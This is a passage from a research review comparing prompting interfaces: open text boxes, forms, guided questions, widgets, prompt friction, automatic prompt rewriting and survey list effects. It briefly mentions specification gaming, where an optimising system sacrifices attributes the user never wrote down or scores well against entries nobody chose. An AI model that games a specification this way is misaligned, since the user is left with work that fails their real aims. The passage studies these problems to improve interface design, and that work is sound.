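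Designers cannot realistically list everything that matters for a complex agent. Wang and Huang note that each tool an agent can use adds something to check, and so does each pair of interacting tools. With ten tools that all interact in pairs, there are at least 55 things to check. If evaluation effort grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of these things that the evaluation covers shrinks towards zero as tools are added. Panels for such agents will have to rely on background knowledge for most of what matters, as prompts already do.

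A designer could at least check whether that reliance is justified. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat the filling of gaps as a problem of generalisation, asking whether a system that learns from some requirements also meets others it has never seen. A self-driving car, for example, might be required to stop fully at stop signs and to avoid rare hazards. They propose holding some requirements back and testing the system on those, much as machine-learning researchers hold back data. They define the mis-alignment gap as the difference between the average violation on the full range of requirements and the average violation on the training ones. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also does well on the training requirements.

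Measuring the gap can take a lot of data. With violations on a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest proposed method needs 3,506 fresh requirements, and ten examples of each, to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A second proposed method needs fewer examples. Both assume that the held-back requirements come from the same source as those the system will face in use. That is plausible for the things most people want from a toast or a flight, which a company could collect in large numbers. It is much less plausible for a wish that only one user has, such as the golf, so a system could pass the test and still leave that wish out.

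## Experiments comparing forms and guided questions with an open text box

In *Prompting Considered Harmful*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris calls prompting "a poor user interface for generative AI systems" and argues that the AI industry should abandon it as quickly as possible. She says prompting began as a way for engineers to test and debug models, and then became the standard interface for everyone else.

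Morris would welcome interfaces that handled ordinary language as people do. People in conversation use context and ask each other to clarify, whereas replacing a word in a prompt with a synonym, or changing a punctuation mark, can change a model's output a lot. She suggests menus and templates for some users and tasks, because these show what a system can do and let people recognise an option instead of recalling it. She also suggests systems that take more initiative in asking users about their preferences.

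The article is an opinion piece and reports no experiment, but it gives a standard for judging one. Users should be able to express their intent, and to know that the system has understood it and will carry it out safely and correctly. To approximate this standard, experiments have measured what users convey in their instructions, how good the output is, or how satisfied users are. Satisfaction is the easiest to measure but the least informative about specification error, because people can enjoy using a tool that doesn't do what they wanted. Output quality has a similar weakness if a stranger judges it, because a stranger wouldn't know that the user wanted a retirement toast to mention golf.

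### Guided questions for building a website

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, University of Waterloo, 2026) compared guided questions with an ordinary chat box. Twelve people from the university, most of them familiar with AI chatbots, each built two small websites: a catalogue of fictional planets and an encyclopedia of fantasy creatures. They used a different interface for each site, and the researchers varied the order. Every site had to display several items and show the details of any item a visitor selected, but the participants decided everything else.

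In the guided version, the participant described the site in one to three sentences, and a Gemini model then wrote multiple-choice questions about it. The questions covered when people would use the site, its tone, its main interactions, what should stand out and what to avoid. Each question had a box for extra details. The software condensed the answers into a single prompt, which the model used to write the code. Asking what to avoid is a direct way to get people to mention attributes that an optimiser might otherwise sacrifice.

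| Measure | Result with guided questions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 15.58 minutes longer | 8.42 to 25.91 longer |
| Words typed in revision prompts | 24.25 fewer | 7.86 to 55.69 fewer |
| Feeling of ownership (1 to 5) | 0.50 higher | 0.468 lower to 1.116 higher |
| "The final result reflected my intentions" (1 to 5) | 0.08 higher | 0.840 lower to 0.925 higher |

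Eight of the 12 people preferred the guided questions. The time difference covers the whole task, so it already accounts for any time people saved on revising. Agarwal and colleagues describe the second result as fewer iterations and revisions, but they counted words, not attempts. People may have typed less because their first draft was better. They may also have settled for what they had after a long session, and several complained about how long the results took.

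The rating of intentions matters most for specification error because only that rating compares the finished site with what the person wanted. Time and typing measure prompt friction, and preference measures how people felt about the process. The average figures suggest that people using the guided questions spent an extra quarter of an hour, typed less and preferred the questions, but ended up with sites that were no closer to what they wanted.

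With only 12 participants, the study could not show whether the guided questions helped or did harm. The confidence interval, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs almost a full point in either direction on a five-point scale, so the effect could have been large either way. Because the interval narrows with the square root of the sample size, the study would have needed roughly 150 participants to estimate the difference to within a quarter of a point.

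The questions may also have changed what people wanted, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Ten of the 12 participants said the guided version made them think harder about what their site should include. If they then judged the result against a more demanding idea, equal ratings could hide a real improvement. On the other hand, one participant said the questions framed "the bounds for what the website would look like". People who take their aims from a list of options are likely to find that the result reflects those aims. The researchers could have separated these possibilities by asking participants to write down what they wanted before seeing either interface, and having someone else check the finished sites against those notes. They acknowledge that they did not systematically assess the quality of the sites.

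### A prompting form in a robotics course

Graded coursework makes it possible to compare interfaces without relying on how users feel about them. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?*, studied 58 paid volunteers in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. For two lab sessions, they randomly assigned 26 students to use a form and 32 to use ordinary ChatGPT. Students using the form first chose whether they wanted to understand, implement or debug something, then filled in fields suited to that choice. The software combined their entries into a prompt. In a third session, everyone used ordinary ChatGPT.

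The study measured more than most do: what students conveyed, the quality of their code, how much they learned and what they thought of the tools. Teaching assistants graded the code and labelled each prompt, for instance by whether it made a clear and explicit request. The analysis covers the second and third sessions.

While the form was in use, students who had it wrote a higher proportion of clear development prompts, which are requests for code or solutions (p = 0.036, below the conventional significance threshold of 0.05). The two groups did not differ significantly in clarity across all prompts, in how much detail they gave or in how often they sought to understand something. The significant result was one of three similar tests on development prompts in that session, and a standard correction triples its p-value to about 0.11, so it is weak evidence that the form improved what students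 conveyed.

The researchers found no difference between the groups in performance or learning. Clear development prompts were associated with larger learning gains only in the third session, when nobody had the form. A similar analysis of the second session found no significant link. The study therefore did not show, in any one session, both that the form made prompts clearer and that clearer prompts increased learning.

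The difference in clear prompts disappeared once the researchers removed the form. This is discouraging for teachers who hope a form will train students to write better prompts, but it is a much weaker objection to a form that stays in the product.

Among students with the form, 46% sent at most three prompts, compared with 25% of the others. Brender and colleagues interpret this as disengagement but did not test the difference. The percentages correspond to 12 of 26 students and 8 of 32, and a chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.09, or 0.16 with the usual correction for small samples. Students with the form may also have got more done with each prompt, since both groups completed similar numbers of tasks. If they did disengage, an analysis of prompt quality would not detect it, because a form can improve the prompts people send while discouraging them from sending more.

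Afterwards, 60% of the students who had used the form wanted to use only ChatGPT in future, 12% wanted only the form, and 20% would use both. The most common reason for preferring ChatGPT was that the form added nothing of value. Only two of the 40 reasons given were about having to fill in several sections. One student who liked the form wrongly believed that its model had been specially trained on the course. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a form could make people trust the answers more without making the answers more accurate, which would add error at the checking stage.

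The null results on grades and learning need the same caution as the Waterloo ratings. With groups of 26 and 32, a standard significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is about 13 percentage points on the test after the second session. A form that raised scores by five points would be well worth having, but this study would probably not have detected it. Brender and colleagues acknowledge their limited statistical power.

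### A template for a system with a narrow vocabulary

Structure had a much clearer benefit in an experiment at IBM. In *Grounding with Structure*, Do, Brachman and colleagues (2024) asked 80 crowdworkers with little programming experience to write sentences that a system would turn into small programs. In one task, whenever someone reported a problem in ServiceNow, the program had to search Slack for related channels and update tasks in Asana.

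The researchers took the word "grounding" from the study of conversation, where it refers to how speakers establish that they have understood each other. Each of the four interfaces went to 20 people:

- The control was an open box. It came with an example sentence, and after each attempt it displayed a diagram of the resulting program and highlighted the words the system had recognised.
- The grounding interface asked only for the names of the applications at first. The system then proposed a complete sentence for the user to edit.
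- The multiple grounding interface worked in the same way but offered two sentences.
- The structured grounding interface also proposed a sentence, but users edited it by filling in blanks in a template: "When there's a [trigger event] on [application], [action] on [application]".

| Interface | Tasks completed | Mental load (out of 20) | User's turns per task | Feeling of constraint (out of 7) |
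|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 15.2 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Grounding | 35% | 13.8 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Multiple grounding | 35% | 14.3 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Structured grounding | 63% | 10.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

People with the template got the target program from their sentence significantly more often than people with the open box (p = 0.01), and they reported a lower mental load (p = 0.02). They also felt slightly less constrained, although the researchers had expected the template to feel restrictive. Perhaps an open box feels more restrictive than a set of blanks when most sentences typed into it don't produce the intended program.

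The structured interface offered proposed sentences and a template, while the control had neither. Comparing the structured interface with the plain grounding interface isolates the effect of the template, and the gap in success is still large (63% against 35%). However, Do and colleagues report only one significant difference in success between individual interfaces, the one between the structured interface and the control.

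The participants also did not have to decide what they wanted. The researchers gave them a diagram of the program they had to produce, so nobody wanted something unusual that the template might have no blank for. The experiment measures how well people can express a goal that someone has already fully specified, which leaves out much of what makes prompts go wrong.

The system also matters because it was a parser that matched words to a fixed catalogue of triggers and actions, not a language model. The template gave users the sentence structure the parser handled best. One participant got the right program only after typing "retrieveall channel on Slack", an example of the gulf of execution users faced before language models. A language model would probably understand a request to find the Slack channels, so there would be less for a template to correct, although Do and colleagues expect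 their findings to extend to language models.

Even after a user completes a form, the format in which the answers reach a language model can affect how the model interprets them. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared a simple prompt with a structured specification in two formats, raw JSON (a data format meant for software) and readable text. With 180 outputs for each, the mean score for alignment with the user's goal was 4.34 for the simple prompt, 4.09 for the JSON and 4.61 for the readable text. The study tested prompt formats, not people using different interfaces, and its analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. If the result holds up, a form could collect more information than a text box and still do worse because its designers passed the answers to the model in a poor format.

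In the same paper, the simple prompt scored high on adherence to constraints. The paper calls this score inflated, presumably because a short prompt sets few constraints for the output to break. Judging outputs only against the written instruction therefore tends to favour vague instructions.

### Widgets and panels that users liked

*PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2026) introduces a writing tool with a more flexible kind of structure, and writers were enthusiastic about it. Users arrange small controls, or widgets, around a draft to set things such as the tone of a letter or the names of characters in a story. The software suggests widgets and values for them, and users can add their own. The model then rewrites the draft to match these settings.

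In the first lab study, 18 people wrote an email and a short story with PromptCanvas and did the same with a chat interface that used the same model. They rated PromptCanvas at 82.1 on the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire scored out of 100, and the chat interface at 61.7. Another 18 people compared PromptCanvas with Wordcraft, an existing structured writing tool, and rated them at 83.3 and 56.4 respectively. Ten people from the first study then used a revised version of PromptCanvas for two weeks and rated it at 79.7, with no other tool for comparison.

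These studies were also small, but the confidence interval for the difference from chat is well above zero, at 9.6 to 31.3 points. They are good evidence about satisfaction, but the index covers enjoyment, exploration, expressiveness, immersion and whether the results seemed worth the effort, and a writer could rate all of these highly for a story quite unlike the one they had intended. The second lab study asked a more relevant question, about control over the final text, and ratings averaged 5.9 out of 7 with PromptCanvas and 4.3 with Wordcraft. Ratings of authorship did not differ significantly. Participants worked on a video call with the researchers, which may have led them to rate the new tool more generously.

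One participant, writing about AI robots, had considered only a future in which AI controls society. A suggested widget led them to add AI's interference in national politics, which they said they would not have thought of. The widget helped them form an aim as well as express one. A control that affects the whole draft, however, leaves the user with more to check. Another participant found it hard to tell which parts of the text had changed after applying widgets, whereas a third liked that Wordcraft changed only the sentence they had highlighted.

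In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce that burden by highlighting the phrases that each widget influences. Their system turns parts of an ordinary prompt into controls, so that "funny" becomes a slider and "3 paragraphs" becomes a number the user can raise or lower. In a study with 12 people, participants reached target preferences more precisely with these controls than with text alone. This is better evidence than a satisfaction score because it compares the output with an aim. But the widgets also used a new technique that adjusts the model's word probabilities, and typed requests such as "a bit funnier" did not. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the technique.

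ACAI, an advertising tool from Google DeepMind, looks most like a conventional panel. Karnatak, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Generative AI Design Space through Structured Prompting and Multimodal Interfaces*, designed it after interviewing six small business owners in Manchester. One owner had asked an AI tool to be funny, found that this was "quite subjective" and had to edit the result heavily. ACAI has three panels:

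- The branding panel takes colours, fonts, logos and brand values.
- The audience and goals panel takes the target customers, the purpose of the advertisement and the emotions it should produce.
- The inspiration board takes reference images. A model describes parts of each image in words, and the user can add those descriptions to the instruction.

The inspiration board lets people convey a style that they can recognise but can't describe, but it is unknown whether it works better than a text box. In *ACAI for SBOs*, Karnatak, Baranes and colleagues (2025) had 16 owners in London try the prototype and interviewed them about it. They report that structured inputs make outputs more likely to fit the brand than a free-text prompt would, but no participant did the same task with free text, so the comparison rests on people's memories of other tools. The research team had also filled in some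 fields beforehand, and a human designer drew the one finished advertisement that each owner saw.

This evidence is formative and mostly concerns satisfaction. It can guide a design but can't show that the design reduces error. A table of related systems in Amin and colleagues' paper lists a lab comparison for ACAI in which structured prompts increased consistency, but neither ACAI paper describes one.

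The interviews still suggest a benefit and a risk of using fields. One owner liked being able to separate images that the advertisement had to include from images that should only inspire it, a distinction that a user might not think to type. The same owner wanted to set how much each input counted, which would introduce the risk of wrong weights that Cross and colleagues analysed.

Preferences vary across these studies, from two-thirds of participants preferring guided questions at Waterloo to 12% wanting only the form at EPFL. Familiarity may explain part of the difference. Nine of the 40 reasons the EPFL students gave were that they were used to ChatGPT. In *Effects of UI Abstraction on Non‑Expert Prompting Workflows in Generative AI*, a master's thesis with ten participants, preferences between a free-text box and a guided form also depended on familiarity and comfort. A preference based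 on habit is weak evidence of which interface lets users convey more.

### Testing an instruction against later choices

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran the largest comparison, which also has the best measure of what people conveyed. Their study, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had 388 participants and was preregistered, meaning that they published their analysis plan in advance. Some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, others spent up to five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, and some labelled examples. The tasks covered which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The other experiments with people had 80 participants or fewer, and those from 2025 and 2026 had at most 58.

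Each participant then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements using only what the participant had supplied. If GPT-4 gave "yes" an 80% probability, the score was 0.8 when the participant answered "yes" and 0.2 when they answered "no". The researchers tracked how the score changed with each minute of the participant's time, so a method could not rank higher merely by taking longer.

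This design tests how well the system predicts people's choices, so it doesn't need to ask them whether the result matched their intentions. For example, someone who writes that they enjoy articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their serve. They might not notice that their description is ambiguous, but a system that misread it would do badly at predicting which articles they chose, even if they were satisfied with what they had written.

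GPT-4's questions often drew out more useful information than the paragraphs did. Participants also reported that the questions took less effort to answer and raised considerations they had not anticipated. These results are the best support here for Morris's suggestion that systems should take more initiative in asking about preferences.

The experiment supports forms less strongly than it supports guided questions. GPT-4 could choose each question in light of the previous answers, and participants could reply at whatever length they liked, while the fields in a form are usually the same for everyone. The 388 participants were also spread over 14 combinations of method and subject, which left only about 28 in each. GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions, so it may have asked for information that suited its own way of predicting. Newer models might ask better questions, but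 they might also infer more from a short paragraph, so the advantage of guided questions today could be larger or smaller.

Li and colleagues' measure also covers only prediction. No system in their study, or in any of the others here, searched hard for ways to score well on what the user had entered. The experiments can show errors in expressing a goal and sometimes in interpreting it, but they offer almost no evidence about whether a form makes specification gaming more or less likely.

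### Whether to replace the text box or add to it

None of these experiments tested an interface without typed language. Even the most structured ones left people plenty to write.

| Study | People | What people still typed | Measure closest to their aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 12 | A description, optional details and revisions | Their own rating of whether the site reflected their intentions |
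| Brender and colleagues | 58 | The contents of each field | Grades on tasks set by the course |
| Do and colleagues | 80 | Applications, triggers and actions | Whether the program matched a given target |
| Amin and colleagues | 18 in each lab study | Prompts, widget values and parts of the draft | Their own rating of control over the text |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 | The original prompt | How precisely they reached target preferences |
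| Li and colleagues | 388 | Answers to the model's questions | Predictions of their later judgements |

The experiments therefore tested adding structure to typed language, and Morris's call to phase out prompting remains untested. Adding structure helped most when a system understood only certain sentences, or when a model asked about preferences that people had not spelled out. Participants also valued being able to write for themselves, which a panel without a text box would not allow. Three of the 12 participants at Waterloo wanted more open-ended input to add their own ideas, and the PromptCanvas writers strongly preferred being able to edit the draft by hand.

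## Experiments on adding and removing effort in prompting

Forms and guided questions change both the structure of an instruction and the effort of giving it, so comparing them with a text box doesn't show which change mattered. For example, the guided questions at Waterloo took an extra 15 minutes, and the EPFL form may have discouraged some students from sending prompts. Other researchers have kept the text box and changed only the effort, either by making short prompts slow to submit or by having software write the missing detail.

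Prompt friction can have two opposite effects. Someone who has to spend longer on a request may work out what they want and put more of it into words, or they may say less and even give up. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, offer a simple model that captures the discouraging effect. The quality of the output is

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx),

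where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort they put into prompting. Each unit of effort costs k, and the user maximises Q − kx. They therefore choose x = ln(θs/k)/(θs) and get a quality of 1 − k/(θs). If θs is 0.5, doubling the cost from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts effort from 4.6 to 3.2 and quality from 0.90 to 0.80. The formula has no place for the benefit of thinking, because its user knows the aim from the start.

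People seem to put little detail into their requests when nothing requires it. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao et al., 2026) used an automated tool to rate 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai. The most common specificity score was 2, on a scale where 1 meant a vague, high-level goal. Average specificity was 21% higher in high-stakes conversations than in trivial ones, and the number of turns was nearly twice as high (12.4 versus 6.5). The tasks also differed, so the stakes may not have caused either difference. But if people already save their effort for requests that matter, an interface that penalises every short prompt will waste some of their time.

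### Making short prompts costly

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, first tested the effect of prompt length. They gave 31 crowdworkers three nouns at a time and had them produce stories of 150–200 words. Participants rated their psychological ownership, the feeling that a story was theirs, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 1.8 after a three-word prompt, 3.9 after a prompt of 50–100 words and 4.6 after one of 150–200 words, compared with 6.3 when participants wrote the whole story themselves. In a second experiment, with 34 people, even longer prompts did not increase ownership further.

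A further experiment, with 156 people, tested a way to lengthen prompts without forcing anyone to write more. Some participants had to hold down the submit button for a time that shrank as the prompt grew and reached zero at 150 words. Prompts averaged 35 words with an ordinary button, 77 with a maximum delay of 20 seconds and 75 with a maximum of 60 seconds. A progress bar with no delay made no significant difference, so the delay itself seems to have lengthened the prompts. Most people with a delay wrote either at most 50 words or at least 150. One who kept to short prompts explained that "it required far less time and effort to hold down the button".

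Joshi and Vogel, in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2026), tested whether such effort also increases ownership. Each of 29 crowdworkers wrote one prompt with an ordinary button, one with a button they had to hold for up to 60 seconds, and one with a slider they had to pump up and down as many as 225 times. Longer prompts required less holding or pumping, and prompts of 150 words required none. Another 30 people used the same interfaces, but whenever they stopped typing, the software suggested a question about the story, such as how two characters became friends.

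| Median result | Ordinary button | Held button | Pumped slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Ownership (0 to 100) | 28.3 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| Frustration (0 to 100) | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Words, with suggested questions | 19 | 155 | 150.5 |
| Ownership, with suggested questions | 39.5 | 59.1 | 49.4 |

In the first group, both forms of added effort significantly increased prompt length, ownership and frustration. Participants always used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain part of the difference. With the held button, 16 of the 29 participants did not change the length of their prompt after first trying to submit. One of them had written 150 words, and the other 15 accepted the wait.

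The suggested questions had little effect with the ordinary button but added more than 100 words when short prompts were penalized. The extra words did not significantly increase ownership. The medians of 155 and 150.5 words are just above the 150-word threshold, which suggests that many participants wrote until the gauge was full, whether or not they had more to say.

Interfaces that require a minimum prompt length use word count as a proxy for thought, and users can game it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) designed a chatbot that rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words, but the rule was so easy to get round that they added a check against repetition. They tested six kinds of friction, including this one, with 24 people, and all six increased workload, time and ownership. They concluded that friction helped when people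 put the effort into formulating or interpreting a response, but got in the way when they put it into satisfying the constraint.

Another of Chen and Gero's designs made users draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replied. Someone requesting a toast for Taylor would then be able to judge the chatbot's draft against their own plan. However, Chen and Gero measured ownership and memory, not whether the final text was what the person wanted.

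A sense of ownership is a poor substitute for that measure. One person who pumped the slider felt closer to the story because "I sort of had to work for it", but pumping a slider adds nothing to the specification. The stories resembled the prompts more when submitting a short prompt took extra effort, probably because the longer prompts gave the model more to use. But the participants had started with three nouns and no story in mind, so there was no earlier aim to compare the result with.

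These studies also show little about how often people give up on writing a prompt, since the crowdworkers had to submit one to finish a paid task. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a small study of designers who encountered friction in an AI system's output, found that those who trusted the system too much were the least willing to accept the friction. If people respond the same way to friction in prompting, optional friction will mostly reach those who are already careful.

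### Checklists and clarifying questions

A checklist directs the extra effort towards content. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared three ways of prompting ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to summarise, explain, plan and code. The raw prompt was short and basic. The checklist prompt specified a role or rules, the context and the format of the answer. In the third condition, the model asked up to three clarifying questions before it started.

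| Condition | Mean quality (out of 8) | Mean turns | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt | 5.67 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 | 683 |
| Clarifying questions | 6.67 | 1.96 | 937 |

The checklist prompts were longer but used fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) in total because they led to shorter answers. The turn counts make the raw prompts look better than they were, since nobody went back to improve a weak answer.

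The task content seems to have changed between conditions, although Ghosh says it stayed the same. One raw prompt was "Generate code for user input", while its checklist version asked for a Python program to test whether a string is a palindrome. Either the researchers wanted a palindrome checker from the start and the raw prompt left out most of the task, or the checklist version added a new requirement. Similarly, "Plan a vacation in Europe" became a request for a week-long trip for two adults on about $2,500, with vegetarian-friendly food and no driving.

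The research team supplied the extra information, so the scores show that models do better with more information, but not that a checklist would lead an ordinary user to remember the vegetarian food. The team also scored the answers without independent blind raters, so it may have favoured the checklist.

Clarifying questions are a fairer test of whether a system can draw out wishes the user left out. The results depended heavily on the model. Claude scored slightly higher with questions than with the checklist (7.38 against 7.25), while Grok scored much lower (5.50 against 7.38). Three short questions may have been too few to recover everything in the holiday checklist.

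### Rewriting prompts automatically

Software can remove effort from prompting by writing the extra detail itself. To test this, Jahani and colleagues gave 1,893 people 25 minutes to reproduce a picture as closely as possible, using at least ten prompts. They randomly assigned each person to one of three OpenAI image generators: DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt without the participant's knowledge. The rewriting usually added detail or rephrased the request, and it was OpenAI's default for software developers using DALL-E 3.

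Without prompt rewriting, people using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than those using DALL-E 2, by 0.19 standard deviations, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. This produced about half of the gain, and the rest came from people adapting their prompts. The adapted prompts did not significantly improve results on DALL-E 2, so the benefit of the extra detail depended on the model's ability to use it.

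The longer prompts are surprising because the formula above predicts that people will put less effort into prompting a better model when effort is a small burden (when θs is more than about 2.7 times k). Participants may have learned from each picture which details were worth adding, and the formula does not include this learning.

GPT-4's rewriting reduced the benefit of DALL-E 3 by 58% (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). The rewritten prompts often contained details or phrasing that didn't fit the target picture, and participants couldn't see the text that had caused the errors. The true reduction may be somewhat larger, because the researchers could not completely turn off rewriting in the comparison group.

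A second experiment had 1,857 people design logos from short briefs. Better prompts accounted for about 7% of the gain from DALL-E 3, a contribution that was not statistically significant. The quality score was 3.2% higher when GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, with a confidence interval of −5.6% to 12.1%. One explanation is that many different logos can satisfy a brief, so an added detail is less likely to be a mistake. But a language model judged the logos against the brief, not against what each participant had in mind, so a logo could score well even if GPT-4 had replaced the participant's idea with a different one.

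The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2026) discloses that two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which supported the research, and that another is a visiting researcher at OpenAI. The finding about rewriting reflects badly on an OpenAI default, so these ties are unlikely to explain it.

### Turning one sentence into eight fields

The 5W3H framework goes further than rewriting by using a form with eight fields: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much and how it should feel. The user writes a sentence for the first field, and the website lateni.com completes the other seven. Peng Gang created the framework and the website, founded the company Huizhou Lateni AI Technology, and is the sole author of the studies. Peng discloses that no independent party took part in the latest one, which includes the user study.

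*Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) compared forms that a person carefully wrote with forms that software expanded from one sentence. Three models each carried out 60 tasks in three languages. Another model scored each output from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the user's goal.

| Language | One sentence | Expert-written form | Machine-expanded form |
|---|---|---|---|
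| Chinese | 4.34 | 4.61 | 4.49 |
| English | 4.49 | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| Japanese | 4.64 | 4.44 | 4.39 |

The two kinds of form did not differ significantly in any language. Each average covers 180 outputs, so a large difference in these scores is unlikely. But the single sentence scored significantly higher than both forms in English and Japanese. The advantage for structured text in Peng's earlier 5W3H paper came only from the Chinese outputs.

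The scoring method makes all these comparisons hard to interpret. The judge checked the output against the form if there was one, and otherwise against a guess at what the user probably wanted. If the software made up a requirement and the model met it, the judge would count that as success. The same model, DeepSeek-V3, expanded the sentences, produced a third of the outputs and judged all of them. The single-sentence prompts were also run with more randomness than the others. Peng acknowledges these problems.

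*Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026) fixed some of these problems by using separate models for expanding, answering and judging, and the same randomness setting throughout. Machine-expanded forms now averaged 4.93, ahead of hand-written forms at 4.68 and single sentences at 4.46. But the study still had no independent statement of what any user wanted.

In one exception, GPT-4o scored lower in Japanese with the expanded form (4.60) than with the sentence (4.95). On the harder tasks, the judge noted that answers lacked quantitative data and visual elements requested in the form. The software had written those requests, so the model may have lost marks for omitting things no person had asked for.

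The same paper reports a study in which 50 people brought their own tasks and used their usual chatbots. They first submitted one sentence, then the machine-completed form, and finally their edited version of the form. Average satisfaction rose from 3.16 to 3.66 and then 4.04 out of 5. Participants reported needing an average of 1.62 rounds of interaction with the form, compared with 4.05 without it.

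All participants repeated the same task in that order, so by the third attempt they had already read two answers and had had more time to work out what they wanted. Peng calls this a fundamental limitation and says the design cannot separate the benefit of the form from the effect of learning. Participants also came through personal networks and social media, and 64% worked in technology or engineering.

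### When software's guesses become the user's wishes

In the user study, 32% of participants changed nothing in the completed form and another 50% changed one or two fields. Peng treats this as evidence that the software guessed well, but people who barely read the form would produce the same figures. A few participants mistook the form for the finished answer, so they probably weren't checking whether it matched what they wanted.

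In an example from Peng's earlier paper, a chemist used the tool to plan research on a cold-storage material. The completed form set a three-month schedule, named government agencies among the audiences and specified a tone of "urgency and optimism". The chemist reviewed and lightly edited it, and found the resulting plan useful. But the form does not distinguish what the chemist wanted from what the software guessed. If three months was only a guess, an agent that treated it as a firm limit could reject the best material because testing it would take four months.

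A wrong guess can be worse than an empty field. The agent could treat a blank schedule as undecided and ask about it, but if the software fills it in, the agent may assume the user chose the entry. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, it would be inferring a preference from a choice the user may never have considered.

An unchanged entry can be weak evidence that the software guessed correctly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software guesses a field correctly 80% of the time and users never change a correct guess. If users fix half of the wrong guesses, an unchanged entry is correct 89% of the time. If they fix only a tenth, it is correct 82% of the time, barely more often than the guess alone. Errors also add up across a form, so software that gets each of seven fields right 90% of the time, independently, gets all seven right only 48% of the time.

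Automatic completion gives users less to express but more to check, so errors can shift from stating the goal to checking the entries. Designers could limit the harm from these errors by marking the entries the software wrote and passing those marks to the agent, so that it treats those entries as guesses.

To detect this problem, a study needs a record of what the person wanted that is separate from the completed prompt. The target image served as that record in Jahani and colleagues' picture experiment, where the details that GPT-4 added showed up as worse matches. Their logo experiment had only the brief, which could reveal a missing element but not a lost idea. Peng's comparisons of outputs had no such record. Participants in Peng's user study knew their own aims, but their satisfaction ratings and edits wouldn't reveal a wrong entry they hadn't noticed. Ghosh's checklists came from the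 research team, so they couldn't show whether software would misstate a user's wishes. Joshi and Vogel's software suggested questions and left participants to write the answers, which keeps the software from adding words to the prompt but may still influence what people write.

Even the picture experiment can't detect every form of the problem. Its participants could see the target throughout, so a plausible addition could not change their minds about what to make. Someone planning a holiday has no such reference. If they see "vegetarian-friendly food" in a completed form, they might realise they had forgotten to mention it, or they might accept it because it sounds reasonable, and they could be equally satisfied either way.

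## Evidence from surveys, prescriptions and other established forms

Split-sample experiments are a standard way for survey researchers to measure how much a suggested answer, such as the vegetarian food in the completed holiday form, changes what people say. They randomly give some respondents a question with a list of answers and the rest the same question without the list. The groups differ only by chance, so a large difference in their answers must come from the list. Surveys only record what people say, but pharmacists act on electronic prescriptions and software acts on home-automation rules, so researchers can also use these forms to study what happens when an entry is wrong.

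### Survey questions with and without a list

After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which issue mattered most to their vote. Some heard five issues in random order and could name another, while the others answered in their own words. The first two rows below come from Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, and the third is the remainder.

| Answer | With the list | Without the list |
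|---|---|---|
| The economy | 58% | 35% |
| An issue that was not on the list | 8% | 43% |
| One of the other four listed issues, or no answer | 34% | 22% |

The list cut the share of unlisted answers by 35 percentage points and raised the share naming the economy by 23 points. Some voters may have cared most about the economy but not thought of it until the interviewer read it out. Others may have had a different issue in mind and settled for one they heard. Still others may have had the same concern either way but described it differently, for example as "my mortgage" to the open question and "the economy" to the closed one.

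Replacing "my mortgage" with "the economy" keeps the aim but drops the detail an AI system would need to act on it. The poll can't distinguish between the three possibilities because each respondent answered only one version.

Voters who heard the list could name something else, but only 8% did. A menu with an "Other" option is therefore not equivalent to a text box.

The wording of an option also matters. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy and 34% foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism". Domestic policy fell to 33%, and 52% chose the war on terrorism. The war on terrorism was part of foreign policy, so the broader option should have attracted at least as many people if respondents had thought through what it covered. A traveller might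 similarly ignore a "comfort" setting but choose "enough legroom".

Labels can also leave out drawbacks. In January 2003, 68% of respondents favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question included the possibility of thousands of casualties among US forces. Software menus tend to show an option's benefit ("fastest", "cheapest") but not what the user gives up for it.

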